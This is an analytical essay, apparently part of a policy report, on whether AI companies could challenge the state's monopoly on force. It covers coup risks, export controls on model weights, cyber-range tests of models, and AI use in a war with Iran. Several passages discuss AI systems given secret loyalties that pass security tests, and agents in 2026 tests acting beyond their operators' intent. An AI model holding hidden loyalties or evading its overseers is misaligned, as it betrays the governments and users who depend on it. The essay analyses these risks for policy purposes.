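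One is that leaders could replace people with AI that is openly loyal to them. In the report's military example, a country buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival is threatening it. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. Once in power, a ruler with such an army could use machines to replace even the allies who helped him.

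AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive whose company uses AI to build AI could tell one generation of systems to hide a loyalty to him in the next, which would do the same to its successors. Eventually the company might sell robots to the army that pass every security test and then help him take over. Davidson and colleagues think the greatest risk of secret loyalties comes from company leaders. At present an executive would need help from engineers, who might refuse or talk to the press. A company's power therefore depends on human cooperation, as a state's does, and automation weakens this check on both.

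In the remaining route, a few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI systems could use them to plan, persuade and hack their way to power, even if the army used no AI. Competition between several companies would make this harder, but the risk would still be serious, according to the report. The report also warns that the number of leading developers may shrink, because costs rise or because a government merges them into a single project. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a company at the technological frontier might be able to build its own automated army from scratch.

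Outsiders know that Lantern's founder is kind, but that is less reassuring now, because they do not know what his system would do if a senior employee had secretly given it other instructions. Nationalizing Lantern would not remove that doubt, because any hidden loyalty would come with the software.

### Whether law can bind machines

The natural reply is that law and institutions can bind automated forces too, perhaps better than they bind people. People have never reliably refused improper orders. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, but the next official in line carried out the order. Soldiers who can disobey a tyrant can also disobey an elected government, as Chile's armed forces did when they overthrew theirs that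 same year. A machine that reliably followed the law would not stage a coup, and inspectors could test it on thousands of hypothetical orders before anyone armed it.

Automated militaries might even make possible commitments that human armies cannot guarantee. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two countries could sign a treaty and verifiably restrict their automated militaries to obey it. A country could perhaps bind its military to its own constitution in the same way. The paper acknowledges the risk that such a commitment could last indefinitely, even if everyone came to regret it.

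Davidson and colleagues accept much of this reply. They expect people to press for military AI that obeys the law, and they believe countermeasures could make the risk of a coup very low if work on them starts early enough. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. If AI also comes to draft and interpret the law, citizens may no longer understand the rules meant to restrain it.

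The two papers conflict less than this suggests, because they address different dangers. A law-abiding robot army is a good defence against a general who plans a coup, but a poor one against a legislature that slowly removes people's rights by lawful means, since the robots would enforce each new law. Human soldiers and officials have sometimes refused to carry out orders that were cruel but legal.

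A president planning a coup would also have to win over far fewer people if the army were automated, perhaps only those who control its software updates. The reply shows that automated forces can be lawful, but only if institutions keep those few people in check, and a country would have to build those institutions before it replaced its soldiers.

Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that the armed forces should buy it from several independent providers. They want independent experts to examine models for hidden loyalties, and security strong enough to stop a company's own executives from tampering. They also advise governments not to merge AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. This advice is hard to reconcile with the idea that the safest place for a decisive military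 capability is always the state, because a single government project would put both the capability and the means of hiding a loyalty in it within reach of the same small group.

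## How law has separated weapons from technology with civilian uses

Noah Smith and Dwarkesh Patel both accept that a government may keep nuclear bombs to itself. They disagree about whether a frontier AI model is more like the bomb or the industries that made the bomb possible. Governments have made similar choices about uranium, encryption software and, since January 2025, the weights of AI models. These rules had to specify what a private person could own, sell or send abroad, so they are more exact than most of the comparisons in the argument over Anthropic.

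### How the United States gave up the fuel and kept the bomb

Congress initially put the production, ownership and use of fissionable material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that a bomb needs) under government control, through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. *Nuclear Power*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, calls this a government monopoly over both civil and military uses. Even an electricity company could not own the fuel for a reactor. Mining companies could still own uranium ore, so the monopoly began only once the ore was processed into material that a weapon could use.

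The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the programme from the Army, owned the weapons. The armed forces did not receive them automatically. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the Act lets the president direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the military but does not mention who may order their use. Congress combined the monopoly on force with civilian control by barring private owners and giving the weapons to a civilian agency rather than the military.

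Congress relaxed the government's nuclear monopoly in two stages. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies build and run reactors under licence. According to a summary on the customs-law website CustomsMobile, Section 52 of the Act kept all "special nuclear material" (the new name for fissionable material) in government ownership, so companies had to lease their fuel. A decade later Congress let them own it. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, credited the change to progress in generating electricity from reactors. From the middle of 1973, companies had to own the fuel for their power reactors. Congress also removed its earlier finding that the United States had to own the material, but according to CustomsMobile's notes to the statute, the government's powers to control and regulate it did not change.

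Federal law makes it a crime for a private person to build or possess an atomic bomb, but some companies hold material that could go into one. BWX Technologies makes fuel for the Navy's reactors from highly enriched uranium at two plants, in Virginia and Tennessee, under federal licences that require armed guards and exact accounts of the material. Smith's comparison of frontier AI with nuclear weapons therefore supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. The government bars companies from owning bombs, but it lets some hold the most dangerous ingredient because inspectors can establish how much they have and where.

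The US government found it harder to control knowledge of atomic weapons than the weapons themselves. The 1946 Act also restricted information about their design, even if a private citizen had worked it out independently. In 1979 the government used the same rule to try to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A court temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The bomb stayed out of private hands because hardly anyone can enrich uranium or make plutonium. AI model weights are also information, but anyone who copies them needs only computer chips to use them.

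### Encryption as a munition that anyone could own at home

Until 1996 the US Munitions List, which governs exports, included strong encryption software along with guns and missiles. Americans could still write, buy and use the strongest encryption available without permission, and many banks did. Officials called encryption a munition but never treated it as an instrument of force in Weber's sense, because the monopoly he described concerns what people may do inside the country.

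In 1994 the State Department decided that the controls allowed anyone to export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code for several ciphers. But it said that an engineer, Philip Karn, needed a licence to export a disk containing the same code.

In a memorandum of 15 November 1996, President Clinton ordered encryption products moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use goods (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1996). The rule that followed kept on the Munitions List only encryption products specifically designed, developed, configured, adapted or modified for military applications (Federal Register, 1996). A cipher built for a missile's radio link therefore remained a munition, even if it used the same mathematics as a web browser's cipher, which moved to the commercial list.

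Clinton still thought encryption could be harmful, and his executive order (White House, 1996) justified the remaining export controls by what encryption software can do rather than by the information it contains. This is also the most natural way to think about model weights. The order let the Commerce Department consider whether comparable products were available abroad, but did not require it to grant a licence when they were. Such products were often available, and foreigners had been using Pretty Good Privacy, a free American encryption program, since soon after its release in 1991. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export most retail encryption products of any strength after a single technical review.

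Encryption is a good precedent for Patel, who wants governments to control particular dangerous products and leave the general technology alone. It is a weaker precedent for AI systems that can carry out attacks, because encryption can hide a terrorist's message from the police but cannot break into a power station.

### What Resolution 1540 keeps from private hands

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is the nearest thing to Weber's principle in international law. The Council adopted it in April 2004, soon after the discovery that the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan had been running a private trade in nuclear technology. The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. States must also account for and physically protect the materials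 involved.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organization "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. A company that assembles warheads under a government contract is therefore not a non-state actor, but it would become one if it kept a warhead for itself. The definition is nearly a legal version of Weber's clause about permission, and it does not cover private firms as such.

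The resolution does not mention AI and covers only three kinds of weapon. It excludes cyber weapons, however much damage they could do. A model that could help someone design a virus might be covered by the duty to control "related materials", which include technology that could be used to develop the three kinds of weapon. But that category includes only technology already named in a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list, so governments would first have to list the model.

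### The short life of the model-weights rule

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of dual-use goods, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which added model weights to the Commerce Control List. According to JD Supra's summary, exporting the weights of a closed model (one whose developer has not published its weights) would require a licence for any destination if the model was trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. The rule also set security conditions for storing the weights in risky destinations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

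Like the encryption controls, the rule governed exports and did not restrict what Anthropic or OpenAI could own in California. It also exempted published models. A company therefore needed a licence to send unpublished weights to a customer in Brazil, but not to post the same weights online, where anyone could download them, including people in China.

The Trump administration never enforced the rule. Two days before companies had to comply with most of its requirements, the Commerce Department told its staff not to apply them. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, because the Department had announced a repeal without taking the steps to complete it.

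While this rule went unused, the government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which limit its use for tasks such as finding flaws in software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of US export controls of its kind.

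The export licence requirement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models". Digital Policy Alert (2026) also lists the directive as revoked on that date.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule, in force since 19 November, repeals most of the January 2025 framework and deletes the entry for model weights. The remaining controls cover chips and their remote use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the main addition requires exporters of advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based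 in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of what a leading developer uses.

Even the Bureau of Industry and Security's authority to restrict remote access to advanced chips is legally uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that Congress has not passed a bill the Bureau supported to give it this authority. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) does not mention model weights. The June order suggests that officials could still restrict a named model, but no standing US export rule now singles out the weights of powerful models.

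### When software becomes a means of warfare

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The Protocol does not define these terms. The United States has not joined it, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own rules.

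A 2011 US Air Force instruction, *Legal Reviews of Weapons and Cyber Capabilities*, set an unusually clear rule for software. It required a legal review of any software intended to disrupt, degrade or destroy an adversary's computer systems or data, but not of software intended solely to gain access to a system and exploit its data. If two programs used the same flaw to enter a network, one to copy data and the other to wipe the disks, only the second would need a review.

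By that standard, Claude is not a means of warfare when a staff officer uses it to summarize reports. A copy that the military had adapted to disable air-defence computers would be one. A system that recommends targets is harder to classify, because a person still makes the decision but may have only seconds to question the recommendation. A careful government would review it, since "method of warfare" covers how an army fights as well as the weapons it uses.

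Calling a model a means of warfare would have little effect on its maker, because Article 36 places the duty to review on the state and does not address what a company may own.

### Five tests, applied to Claude Mythos 5

Five considerations recur behind these rules, although no statute gives a complete list. Officials have asked what people mostly use a technology for, how much harm a single use could do, whether the dangerous part can be separated from the rest, whether anyone can check who has it, and whether buyers could get a substitute elsewhere.

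The five factors affect different parts of the decision. Severe harm from one use gives the state a reason to claim control. The dominant use shows how many harmless people that control would burden, and separability shows how far the burden can be reduced. Custody and substitutes determine whether the state's claim would succeed, which matters a good deal if the state is defined by the success of its claim.

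Mythos 5 is a useful test case for these legal distinctions because the US government has already had to decide quickly what to do about it.

**Dominant use.** Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected "Glasswing partners" but offered Fable 5 to everyone, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Together, the two had overwhelmingly civilian uses, such as writing software and answering questions. The 1996 approach would therefore put them on the commercial list, except for any version adapted for the military.

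Other rules give much less weight to ordinary use. The government licenses all enriched uranium in private hands, even though most of it now generates electricity. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now an ingredient of plastics, so a tank of it may be a weapon or a raw material. The November 2026 chip rule is stricter still. WilmerHale explains that it exempts a data centre that serves only commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, provided each system is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that work. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, which rules out Mythos 5 and every other chatbot.

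A single nuclear explosion can destroy a city, while a single use of encryption destroys nothing. The harm from one use of Mythos 5, an AI model, falls between these and depends on the request. Almost all requests to such a model are harmless, but an attack on a hospital network could do serious damage in one run. A biological attack would require further steps in a laboratory.

Regulators lack a good measure for deciding which AI models to treat as weapons. Nuclear rules tighten at fixed quantities of uranium, which officials chose with the amount needed for a bomb in mind. The threshold of 10^26 operations measured the computation used to train a model, which is only loosely related to the harm the model can do. It would have covered an enormous weather model but missed a small model that specialized in toxins. If the case for treating a model as an instrument of force depends on what a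 single use can do, officials would need to test each model for the dangerous ability.

Custody of model weights is harder to verify than custody of uranium. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so an audit may confirm that Anthropic still has Mythos 5 but not that nobody else does. The June order exposed a second difficulty. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so to comply, Anthropic had to know the nationality of everyone who used the models. It disabled them for all its customers instead.

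Custody of a model's weights is easier while they are stored on a few guarded computers. Officials could inspect the security around them, log who uses them without safeguards and require reports of any theft, much as they do at the plants in Virginia and Tennessee. These measures would tell officials a great deal about Anthropic's own copy, but they would not help after a leak, when the remaining control would be over the chips needed to run the model. A government can at least count chips, and the November rule also relies on them.

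Controls on encryption weakened because foreigners could get comparable products without American permission. The January 2025 rule therefore exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. The White House's voluntary review of new models, which it completed in August 2026, apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, although the government has not published the details. If open-weight models come to match the closed models the review covers, the exclusion will undermine the review.

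Mythos 5 had few close substitutes when Anthropic released it, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that rivals catch up within months, which suggests that such a lead does not last. A lead of that length can still justify a temporary restriction, but it is a poor basis for a permanent monopoly.

On these four tests, Mythos 5 looks more dangerous than encryption and much harder to keep hold of than uranium. This supports some control over what the model can do, but counts against the idea that the state could reserve such models to itself, as it did fissile material in 1946. How much the state should control depends largely on the remaining test.

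### Whether the version with fewer safeguards is the weapon

AI companies now sell access to dangerous abilities in tiers. Anthropic kept its division between a public model and a restricted one when it moved to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Axios reported in September that the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, while a small group of testers gets the full cyber functions. If this works, the companies have separated the dangerous abilities from the others, and a government could regulate the restricted tier as it regulates military encryption.

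How well it works depends on how the company makes the safer version. The company can train the model further to refuse certain requests, which changes the weights. It can also leave the weights alone and run a separate program, called a classifier, that blocks dangerous requests and answers. With a classifier, both versions can use the same weights, and the company can switch a customer from one to the other by changing the account's settings.

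The separation between reactor fuel and weapons is more reassuring because it lies in the material itself. Ordinary power-station fuel has too low a concentration of uranium-235 to make a bomb, and a thief would need an enrichment plant to raise it. A classifier is separate from the AI model it guards, so anyone who obtains the model's weights gets all of its capabilities. Safeguards that the company trains into the weights are not much better, since someone with a copy can usually train them out cheaply.

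The difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 matters for customers who only send requests to Anthropic's servers. A Fable 5 customer can use the model to write a payroll program but should not be able to get an attack on a bank out of it. If the safeguards hold, it makes little sense to call that customer's access an instrument of force. A partner with Mythos 5 can do more, but the June order applied to both models. Officials may have thought that a way around Fable 5's safeguards made it equivalent to Mythos 5, or they may have named both to be safe. The order gives so little detail that it is hard to tell which.

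The distinction hardly exists for Anthropic. The United States has fitted many of its nuclear warheads with coded locks since the 1960s, but it would not let a company own a warhead just because it had a good lock, especially if the company also had the code. A developer that holds its model's weights and operates the safeguards has the same kind of control over whatever the model can do. Tiers therefore address much of Smith's worry about Eric, the teenager who wants to design a virus, but they don't address his worry about a company that becomes stronger than the state.

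Calling the weights the instrument of force would solve that problem, but it would make every harmless product built on them part of a weapon. A narrower rule could apply only to unrestricted access, meaning the ability to run the model with its safeguards off. It would cover a Glasswing partner, a thief with a copy and Anthropic's own engineers, but not ordinary customers. The company would still own the weights, much as the 1964 law let companies own their fuel.

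Anthropic's approval gives a customer an ability but no right to use it against anyone. Access tiers therefore differ from the authorization of force, which Weber says the state monopolizes, although they resemble it in that Anthropic chose for itself which organizations would get Mythos 5. A partner that searches its own software for flaws uses no force, and one that breaks into a competitor's network commits a crime, whatever Anthropic's terms allow. The choice of partners would begin to look like a private licence to use force only if the authorities stopped prosecuting approved partners for such crimes.

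## How much military capability AI firms hold on their own

A company that holds a model's weights and operates its safeguards can use all of the model's capabilities. Its power against the state therefore depends on how capable the model is. In March 2026 Ben Thompson conceded that models then could not rival the US military. Models have improved greatly since, most visibly at breaking into computer networks. On the public evidence up to early December 2026, no AI company could defeat or defy the US armed forces, but how long that will last is much less certain.

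### What the hacking tests measured

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity in September 2026, the highest level on the company's own scale. The rating means that a model can develop new attacks and carry them out against protected targets by itself, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). A company has reasons to overstate or understate such a rating, since a high one impresses some customers but also invites regulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, provides better evidence.

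In April AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company's network. The network had weak defences and a built-in flaw. AISI then made harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models have now solved the hardest one.

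Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route through it, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a login. Its only instruction was to recover the hash, or scrambled form, of the password for the research section's main administrator account.

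GPT-6.2 Astra solved a cybersecurity simulation of a company network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The two successful models studied the network's protocols and cryptography, tested their guesses about how the systems worked, and wrote their own tools. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation. A failed prediction about a company network is weak evidence about armies, but it is a reason to distrust confident claims about what models will be unable to do next year.

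AISI ran the test with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI can switch them off too, so the result is a fair guide to what the company could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, though a poor one to what an ordinary customer could do.

Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. No security staff were watching the network or responding to intrusions. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes login secrets harder to steal, because it worked badly in the simulation. A router fault let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the researchers calling this a position of "assumed compromise", as though the attacker were already inside. The test is therefore better evidence that the models can move through a network than that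 they can get into one. AISI plans to correct the fault and test both starting positions.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

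Disabling an army's air defences would be much harder than stealing a password hash from a company with no defenders. The attacker would have to reach computers that may have no internet connection, stay hidden from people looking for intruders, and time the damage to coincide with an attack by aircraft or troops. Real AI-assisted attacks have so far caused smaller disruptions. According to Engadget, one disabled some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. The outage was serious for people who depend on those services, but it did not weaken the government's control of the country.

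The tests may also understate what the developer itself could do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". One reason is that a model often does better with more computing power, for example when it can write out a longer chain of reasoning. Early reasoning models stopped improving at roughly the largest amount they had used on a task in training. In the essay *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, November 2026), James Tillman argues that some newer models keep improving far beyond that amount. He thinks this is probably easiest in fields such as hacking, where a model can tell whether it is making progress.

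If Tillman is right, an evaluator that spends a few hundred dollars on each run cannot rule out what a developer might achieve by spending thousands of times as much. OpenAI's advantage over its customers would then come from its supply of chips as well as its freedom to remove safeguards. Tillman thinks developers began to master the technique only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

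### Holding a capability without fully commanding it

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at several organizations, including AISI, did things in tests that their operators had not intended. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. AISI had resumed most of its evaluations by the end of September.

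These incidents make AI companies look more dangerous but less like rival states, because a group that can't control its own forces has a weaker claim to rule. An agent that attacks strangers without orders can do real harm, and the company that built it may find out only afterwards. But to coerce a government, a company would need agents that attacked the right targets, stopped on command and kept the plan secret for weeks.

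Developers are working hard to make their agents more reliable, mostly for commercial reasons, so unreliability may become less of an obstacle to using them for coercion. A company that solved this problem would make its product safer, but also easier to use as a weapon.

### What AI did in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026, and the US military used AI from the first day. It has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and says humans made the final decisions, according to a caption on a Fox News video. In June a senior Pentagon official said the military had used Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's xAI, in the strikes, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) adds that the military's targeting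 programme initially ran on Anthropic's Claude.

Most of the published detail comes from unnamed sources. The Washington Post's sources said Claude worked inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses satellite images and other intelligence. According to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which summarizes the Post's report, the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites the Guardian as reporting that Palantir's system also recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for strikes.

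These accounts leave much of Claude's role unclear. The Business Times opinion article *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026) points out that "target identification" could mean choosing locations to strike or something much less direct, and that nobody has to disclose which. Claude's contribution is also hard to separate from Maven's, because Maven combined Claude with Palantir's own software.

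The system seems to have made the campaign faster. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory.

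AI gave the United States a real but not decisive advantage in the war, even though the country also had aircraft, missiles and an ally. The war does not rule out that a stronger model could be decisive. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, and the failure may have been strategic. But the war is weak support for the idea that a company with a similar model could defeat an army by itself.

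Much of what made Claude militarily useful in Iran came from outside Anthropic. The government supplied the classified intelligence, Palantir the platform, and US and Israeli forces the bombs and the crews to drop them. A copy of Claude on Anthropic's own servers could perhaps produce a list of targets from public information, but Anthropic had no weapons to strike them with.

Supplying the model also gave Anthropic little command over its use. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, Amodei said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played in a strike that killed 120 children at an Iranian school. A military commander who did not know what his forces had done would be failing at his job, but such ignorance is probably normal for a supplier to a classified system.

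Anthropic may not have been able to withdraw Claude during the fighting. One of the Post's sources said that the Pentagon had become heavily dependent on Claude, and that the government could use its legal powers to keep it until it had a replacement. Nobody tested that claim, since Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

Military dependence on AI companies still matters. More than 20,000 military personnel were using Maven by May 2025, according to The Decoder, and an army that plans its strikes with a model could suffer if the model became unreliable. A company could exploit this by threatening to degrade its product or by hiding instructions in it. Such sabotage is a serious security problem because it might make a country lose a war. But it would weaken the state's force without giving the company any of its own, and the company would still need some way to resist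 the police.

### What a company would need to fight alone

Anthropic and OpenAI employ engineers, researchers and sales staff, not soldiers. *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay Dean Ball wrote after joining OpenAI, argues that autonomous systems may soon let states use force without cooperative soldiers or police. If armies no longer needed soldiers, a company's lack of them would matter much less.

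An AI company would also need machines. A model can help design a drone, but someone has to make the motors, batteries and explosives, and a factory producing thousands of armed drones is hard to hide from a government. Cyberattacks don't require such a factory, which is one reason they are the most plausible military capability for an AI company to hold alone. They can damage what runs on computers, but they cannot be used to control a street or protect a data centre from soldiers.

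Elon Musk's companies are a partial exception, because he controls both SpaceX and xAI. Forethought's podcast discussed in November why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Musk would then control a great deal of militarily important equipment as well as a frontier AI developer. However, SpaceX's rockets launch satellites, and they take off from sites that the US government could close.

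AI companies also lack territory. Their data centres stand on land that a state governs, and they use a lot of electricity. A government can cut the power or send police to the building. It can also stop the company from obtaining new chips, most of which come from a single foreign manufacturer. A company could move to another country, but it would then depend on that country's government.

Wealth would help a company overcome some of these shortages, but even the largest companies are small compared with the largest states. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP, while the largest national economy accounts for about a quarter. But 80,000 Hours also warns that advanced AI could make power far more concentrated.

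Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 is consistent with this dependence. The company obeyed the June order on its two strongest models and fought the supply-chain-risk designation in court, winning an injunction in California. In April, an appeals court in Washington sided with the government. Fox News reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. Anthropic said it remained confident the courts would ultimately agree with it.

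Anthropic needed the courts to restrain the government, and the courts' orders are effective only because other parts of the state obey them. A company that could defy the state would have little need of an injunction. Obedience alone does not prove that a company is weak, since it may comply because its leaders respect the law.

### How a short lead could become a large one

Ajeya Cotra accepts that no company has decisive power at present, but argues in Planned Obsolescence that this could change once AI does most of the work of improving AI. She notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. Today, a company that is a few months behind has a slightly worse model. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, those few months would contain years' worth of progress at today's rate, and the leading company could have a vastly more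 powerful system than its rivals.

The same lead in time produces a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If capability doubles every four months, a company with a three-month lead is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power 3/4, or about 1.7. If progress runs ten times faster, capability doubles every 0.4 months, so the same three months contain seven and a half doublings, and the company is ahead by a factor of about 180.

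The result is very sensitive to both numbers:

| Speed of progress | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Three times faster | 1.7 | 4.8 | 23 |
| Ten times faster | 5.7 | 180 | 33,000 |

The gap would take time to open. If the follower goes through the same acceleration three months later, the leader would be about 8 times ahead after one month of fast progress, 38 times ahead after two, and the full 180 times ahead only after three, when the follower's own progress began to speed up. A government that noticed the acceleration quickly would therefore have some time to act, but not much compared with the time it usually takes to pass legislation.

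The meaning of these factors depends on how one measures capability. One natural measure is the length of task a model can complete, in hours of skilled human work. On that measure, a factor of 1.7 separates a 10-hour task from a 17-hour task, and a factor of 180 separates a 10-hour task from one that takes about a year of full-time work. Neither factor is a ratio of military strength, since a model that can do a year's research without help may still be unable to shoot down an aircraft.

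Cotra describes two ways a company could turn such a lead into power over the state. It could sell its AI to the government, whose army and police might come to rely on it entirely because nothing else could defend them against AI that strong. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double agents. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons quickly. Cotra calls this plausible and says it depends on how fast AI improves.

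Companies may have commercial reasons to keep their best systems private. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading company can use its systems to automate AI research and extend its lead. Rivals can learn from products on sale, so the leader may prefer to sell less of what it has.

The shortages described above would limit a company's efforts to develop new weapons, since even a brilliant design has to be manufactured. A superhuman system might find ways around those shortages, for instance by persuading other companies to make parts without telling them what the parts were for. Meanwhile, the government would already have weapons. Cotra's mechanism therefore supports the claim that a company could gain a huge lead in software more strongly than the claim that it could defeat an army soon afterwards.

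### Why the lead might stay small

Noah Smith wrote in April, in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the business of making AI models and that Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up. But he thought Google and several Chinese developers might catch up if progress slowed. In April, Anthropic's models had the most striking results in AISI's simulations, but by December OpenAI's did. AISI had not yet reported testing other developers' models on Zero Energy, so it was too early to conclude that OpenAI alone led.

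According to Haigh, AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by four to six months. He expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Hospitals and shops would then face attackers using models without OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI also could not keep this capability to itself for long, so a state would have little reason to fear the company for having it.

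Cotra's argument starts from these facts, so they do not refute it. The closeness of rivals is reassuring only as long as AI research does not accelerate sharply. A four-month lag puts a rival behind by a factor of 2 at the assumed current speed, but by a factor of about 1,000 if progress runs ten times faster.

Some acceleration has probably begun. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He was arguing that companies should slow down, which is unusual for a chief executive, though his claim of faster progress also advertises his products. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) quotes the passage and advises readers to ignore everything the companies say about AI's risks, because they have repeatedly called for caution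 and then released stronger models.

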